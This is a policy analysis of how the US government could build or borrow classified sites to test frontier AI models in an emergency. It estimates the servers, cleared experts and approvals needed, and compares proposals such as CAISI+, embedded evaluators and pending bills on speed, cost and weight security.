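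The weapons laboratories employ thousands of people with clearances, but few of them have experience getting a model to perform at its best or noticing when it is broken. Many skilled red teamers have no clearance. Because of the need-to-know rule, an NSA hacking expert generally can't grade answers about warhead design, and a weapons physicist may not be allowed to see the software flaws that the NSA keeps secret. The government can bring together people with different skills, as TRAINS is meant to do, but each secret subject needs its own experts, and some of them have to be free when a new model arrives.

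## What an emergency would require

Three cases cover most of what an AI emergency might demand of a classified test site:

1. A developer discovers that an unreleased model is alarmingly good at something dangerous, and the government wants to know within a week how bad it is.
2. Five developers have such models at about the same time, and the government wants to test them all in one week.
3. A model seems too dangerous to release or even to leave on ordinary servers, so a site holds its weights for months while researchers try to make it safe.

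No government appears to have published an estimate of what any of these would take.

### Why the question is live

AI progress seems to have sped up. The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks and took no payment, though it got free use of the company's models. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

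The estimate is less certain than the headline suggests. It rests largely on an index of benchmark scores, which rose 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extrapolates that AI systems could be improving themselves with little human help in less than a year. He calls this extrapolation naive, and it is, but even the lower figures are a problem for anyone planning a test site. If progress stays at twice the old rate, AI will advance as much during an 18-month construction project as it used to in three years. At 1.3 times the old rate, it will advance as much as it used to in about two years.

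Faster progress is not in itself an emergency. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low. But it also found that those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research, and the public learned of this possibility almost four months later. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help competitors. Government evaluators who could read that evidence in a secure room might get an earlier warning.

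Some warnings may now come from the companies. In October, the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to report incidents, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). Timing for the first case would begin with a report.

### How many servers a test needs

A simple formula gives a rough size for the first two cases:

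servers = (tasks × attempts × tokens per attempt) ÷ (tokens per server per day × days)

A server here means a group of chips that holds one working copy of the model. Every input below is an assumption:

| Input | Assumed value | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 2,000 | Nuclear, biological and hacking tests may differ a lot in size |
| Attempts at each task | 10 | Rare successes need more |
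| Tokens the model writes per attempt | 1 million | Long hacking tasks could take far more, and quiz questions far less |
| Tokens per second per server | 1,000 | Depends on the chips, the model and how well the software suits them |
| Days | 7 | Loading and checking the model use up some of them |

The test produces 20 billion tokens. A server generates 86.4 million tokens a day, so testing one model takes just under 232 server-days, or 34 servers for a week. Testing five models in a week takes 166 servers.

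Agencies don't publish the size of their classified tests, so only the number of days has a good public value to put in place of the assumption. The June 2026 executive order lets developers give the government up to 30 days with a model, which would reduce the requirement to eight servers. The other inputs can move the answer much further:

| Change to the assumptions | Servers for one model | Servers for five models |
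|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 166 |
| 30 days instead of 7 | 8 | 39 |
| Only 3 days left after loading the model | 78 | 386 |
| 200 tasks | 4 | 17 |
| 10 million tokens per attempt | 331 | 1,654 |
| 10,000 tokens per second per server | 4 | 17 |
| Small test, fast servers (500 tasks, 5 attempts, 200,000 tokens, 5,000 tokens per second) | 1 | 5 |
| Large test, slow servers (4,000 tasks, 20 attempts, 5 million tokens, 500 tokens per second) | 1,323 | 6,614 |

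A range from 1 to 1,323 servers is far too wide to base a purchase on. An agency could narrow it cheaply by running its own questions on an old model and measuring the tokens and the speed. The requirement will probably grow. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are getting harder to measure. The obvious remedy is longer and harder tasks.

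The number of attempts matters because a model may succeed only occasionally. If it succeeds at a task 1% of the time, ten attempts have only about a 10% chance of including a success. Testers need about 300 attempts for a 95% chance. Making 300 attempts at all 2,000 tasks would take almost 1,000 servers. Adding 300 attempts at the 50 most worrying tasks would raise the total from 34 servers to 58, which seems well worth it.

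More servers also can't speed up a single attempt. A model that writes 100 tokens per second needs almost three hours for a million tokens and more than eleven days for 100 million. If a dangerous task takes 100 million tokens at that speed, evaluators can't test it in a week, however many chips they have.

The 34 servers could require 272 chips or 816, depending on the type of chip, if each server runs one copy of the 2-trillion-parameter model used as an example earlier. Eight of the newest chips might be just enough to hold a copy. With chips that have 100 gigabytes of memory each, a copy would need about 24, including some working memory.

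There is one published figure to compare with this. Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a policy memo with figures from mid-2025, cites other researchers' hypothesis that a cluster for evaluating frontier models needs only 128 to 512 of the best chips. The memo doesn't show a calculation. If each copy of the model writes 1,000 tokens per second, the assumed test would take this long:

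| Chips available | Chips per copy | Copies | One model | Five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 8 | 16 | 14 days | 72 days |
| 128 | 24 | 5 | 46 days | 231 days |
| 512 | 8 | 64 | 4 days | 18 days |
| 512 | 24 | 21 | 11 days | 55 days |
| 2,560 (all of Venado, at Los Alamos) | 24 | 106 | 2 days | 11 days |

A cluster at the top of the memo's range could handle the first case with new chips, but not the second. Venado could handle the first case in a couple of days if Los Alamos made the whole machine available and the developer's software ran well on it.

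The formula doesn't work for the third case because there is no fixed list of tasks. Storing the weights takes one drive. If researchers kept ten copies running for 180 days, they would use 1,800 server-days, almost eight times as much as the one-week test, but only ten servers at any moment. Retraining the model would take more computing power. Keeping the weights secure for 180 days would be harder than meeting these hardware needs.

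### Chips, experts or approvals

Approvals would probably be the first bottleneck. Recorded waits for bringing a model onto a government system range from several months to more than a year, and almost any of them would use up the whole week before anyone could ask the model a classified question. But approvals are the easiest bottleneck to fix in advance, through standing contracts, software approved once and practice with an older model.

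Cleared experts would probably come next. If they reviewed 1% of the 20,000 attempts in the assumed test, at four hours each, they would need 800 hours, or a week's work for 20 people. As a rough check, METR's work at Anthropic took two and a half people eleven weeks, or about 28 weeks of one person's time. The similarity is partly luck, because METR was measuring the speed of research, not looking for weapons knowledge. Done in a week, either amount of work would occupy most of CAISI's staff, which its budget suggests is about thirty people, and would cover only one model. Testing five models in that week would take 100 to 140 people.

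Each classified subject also needs its own experts, so finding twenty people with the right knowledge may be much harder than finding any twenty. AI graders could do some of the reading, but an agency would have to approve them for classified material too, and a person would have to check the most important cases.

For testing a single model, chips look less scarce than experts, unless the developer's software won't run on the site's chips. For five models, there wouldn't be enough of either. This ranking is uncertain because outsiders don't know how many chips an agency could free in a day. A site that could free only 20 would run out of chips before it produced any output for the experts to review.

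### Where the test would take place

The two most ambitious proposals would build something new. The Federation of American Scientists' memo would expand CAISI into CAISI+, with a small air-gapped cluster at Security Level 5 for the most sensitive models. Less sensitive tests would run at the national laboratories. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a summary of the memo by the think tank IAPS, adds access to the Pentagon's secure rooms and computers for highly classified work that the Commerce Department can't originate.

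CAISI+ would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. It would employ 80 to 150 technical staff. By the estimate above, that is enough to test one model in a week, and the top of the range is about enough to test five. Its director could warn the President directly and convene emergency meetings of the National Security Council's senior committees, so a test result wouldn't have to go through the Commerce Department first.

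The weak part of the memo's plan is the schedule, which leaves little time to build and accredit a site that would be the first of its kind. Construction would start 12 to 18 months after the project begins, with full capacity at "18+ months". If the project began in January 2027, construction might start in 2028. The memo warns that CAISI+ would run unacceptable risks of theft if it hosted weights without a secure enough cluster.

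Money is another obstacle. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) describes a draft bill that would give CAISI $100 million a year for three years. The cheapest version of CAISI+ would cost $356 million for setup and three full years of operation.

RAND recommends its secure inference data centers for emergencies, and they would protect the weights about as well as any design proposed so far. They suit the first case, if someone builds one in time. They suit the third less well, because safety researchers usually need to change a model as well as run it, and RAND's design does not allow changes to the software.

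The government could get computing capacity much sooner by borrowing it, under an agreement that gives testers priority on a classified cloud or laboratory computer. This would require little new spending, though it would displace other work. Agencies already rent the classified clouds, so testers would mostly take priority over other agencies, and no new law seems necessary. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence is one of the two leaders of the Super Intelligence Force. He also oversees the agencies that use these clouds, so he is well placed to arrange such an agreement. However, the borrowed machines would not be at level 5, a shortfall that matters most for the models that cause emergencies.

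The government could also leave the weights where they are and send evaluators to the company. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that the draft SAFE AI Act would embed government evaluators inside developers to test models before the company used them internally or released them. This is the best answer to the second case. The 34 servers would be a tiny share of a leading developer's computing capacity, and five companies could each supply their own. The evaluators would also know the model and the engineers before the emergency began.

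Evaluators working inside a company would still need an accredited room for secret questions, and the weights would have only the developer's existing security to protect them.

### What the law could compel

In the third case, chips and buildings are useless unless someone has the power to require the developer to wait, and the June 2026 order gives no official that power.

The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary block the release of an unacceptably dangerous model. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, describes this emergency power as targeted at models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Hashim and colleagues report that the power would take effect almost immediately after enactment, while most of the other measures, presumably including the embedded evaluators, would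 take 18 months. Until then, the government might have to decide whether to block a model without those evaluators.

A halt also has to cover more than one developer to achieve much. METR's figure for all developers, 1.4 times the old rate, implies that rivals would make more than eight months of old-rate progress during a six-month halt. One of them might well reach the same ability before the safety work was done.

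The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, would give the Energy Department 90 days after enactment to set up a program for testing any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over weights, code and training data on request, or pay at least $1 million a day. The bill calls for classified tests, red teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers and, where feasible, independent assessors. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

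This puts the tests close to the weapons scientists and the laboratories' computers, and 90 days is quick. But the text has several gaps that would matter in an emergency:

- It provides no money.
- It has no security standard for the weights it lets the department collect.
- It has no deadline for finishing a test.
- A developer may release its model once it has taken part and handed over the materials, however badly the model did.

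The last gap makes the bill much weaker than its penalties suggest. A developer could cooperate fully, receive an alarming report and release the model the next day. The bill would require the Secretary of Energy to propose options for controlling superintelligence, including "potential nationalization", but those options would need action by Congress.

LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, in a version from June 2026, shows no action on the bill since the Senate referred it to committee on the day it was introduced. In *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, published in September, Stanciuc (2026) found no timetable for a vote on any of three AI bills, including a safety bill from Hawley. Unfinished bills expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so Hawley and Blumenthal would have to reintroduce theirs. The SAFE AI Act, with two Democratic sponsors and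 one Republican, is still a discussion draft.

| Proposal | Speed | Cost | Security of the weights | Independence from developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI+ | At least 18 months; some access to laboratories sooner | $155–275 million to set up, $67–155 million a year | Level 5 planned for the core, lower at partner sites | Government runs the tests, but developers can refuse access |
| RAND's secure inference centers | Unknown; needs detailed design and prototypes | No estimate in RAND's summary | Designed for level 5 | High, if the government owns the site |
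| Priority on classified clouds | Days, if the approvals are already in place | Low, apart from delayed work | Existing protection, probably below level 5 | High, but dependent on a cloud company and voluntary access |
| Evaluators inside companies (SAFE AI Act) | 18 months after enactment for most measures; halt orders almost at once | No estimate found | The developer's own | Government evaluators on company machines |
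| Energy Department program (Hawley and Blumenthal) | 90 days after enactment to set up | No money in the bill | No standard in the bill | High; participation is compulsory |

Independence is hardest to judge for the embedded evaluators. The government would choose and pay them, but they would work beside the company's engineers for months, depend on them for help and perhaps hope for a job at the company. Bank supervisors who sit inside the banks they examine have the same problem. Rotating the evaluators between companies would reduce it, but they would know each model less well.

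They would still be more independent than auditors hired by the companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. That is sooner than anything in the table, and an auditor may be the first outsider to notice an alarming model. But a company that chooses its auditor can choose a lenient one, and an auditor without security clearances can't grade answers about nuclear weapons.

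### Does idle capacity waste money?

A test site that works four weeks a year is idle 92% of the time, and its chips may be obsolete before an emergency comes. The usual answer is to use the chips for daily classified work, which can make room for testing in a crisis. The disruption to that work seems small. If each copy of the model took 24 chips, a one-week test would occupy about a third of a machine like Venado. That is 0.6% of the machine's annual capacity, and four such tests would take about 2.5%.

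Emergencies tend to coincide. If a new model could break into government networks, the NSA's defenders would need chips to run their own AI models in the same week that the testers needed them. Giving testers priority would work much better at a laboratory, where a study of how plutonium ages can usually wait a week. Testers should therefore probably arrange priority access with the laboratories first and treat the intelligence agencies' cloud as a backup.

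Sharing also weakens security, because a site in daily use has more people, software and connections. The third case needs a site used for almost nothing else, and an agreement about priority at a busy computing center cannot provide that.

Leaving the chips idle between emergencies would waste only a fairly small part of the money spent on such a facility. At an assumed $40,000 each, including a share of the server, 512 chips would cost about $20 million, or 7% to 13% of the setup cost of CAISI+. Most of the rest presumably pays for the building, its security and other equipment. The staff could also use the chips between emergencies to rerun tests on old models, look for broken questions and practice loading new weights, which would shorten the longest part of an emergency.

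A small dedicated core, with shared machines for extra capacity, therefore seems better than either alone. CAISI+ has roughly this structure. The memo also suggests asking the National Strategic Computing Reserve, a federal pilot program, about extra computing in an AI crisis, though any machines it found would still need approval for secret work.

### Several developers' weights in one place

In the second case, one site could hold the best models of five rival companies, which would make it an exceptionally attractive target for a foreign intelligence service. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* warns that Chinese state hacking groups have stayed undetected in important American networks for months or years.

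Spreading the models across several sites is not obviously safer. Suppose, for illustration, that each site has a 2% chance of a successful theft each year, that thefts are independent, and that a thief takes everything at the site. If all five models are at one site, the chance of losing all of them is 2%. With one model at each of five sites, the chance of losing all five is negligible, but the chance of losing at least one is 9.6%. The expected loss is 0.1 models per year either way.

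Whether to keep the five models at one site or at five depends on how much a thief gains from stealing a second model. If the five are about equally good at hacking, a state that steals one already has most of what it wants, and a single site is safer. If each has a different dangerous skill, losing all five is much worse than losing one. A single site would also attract more effort from attackers, but the risk of theft there would have to rise from 2% to almost 10% before the government was more likely to lose a model than with five sites at 2% each. One very secure building is also easier to pay for and staff than five.

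A single site has risks besides theft. A fire, a sabotaged cooling system or a failed inspection could stop every test at once, when the tests were most needed. Each developer would worry about the other four learning how its model works. The agency in charge would hold the five most capable models in the country, which should worry people who don't expect every future government to use them well.

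Testing the models one after another would avoid much of this. The same 34 servers could test five models in five weeks, with only one company's weights unencrypted at a time and the rest still at their developers. The government would have to decide which model was most alarming and accept a delay of up to a month for the others. If it couldn't wait, each developer's weights would need their own machines and encryption keys inside the building, with no connection between different developers' machines.
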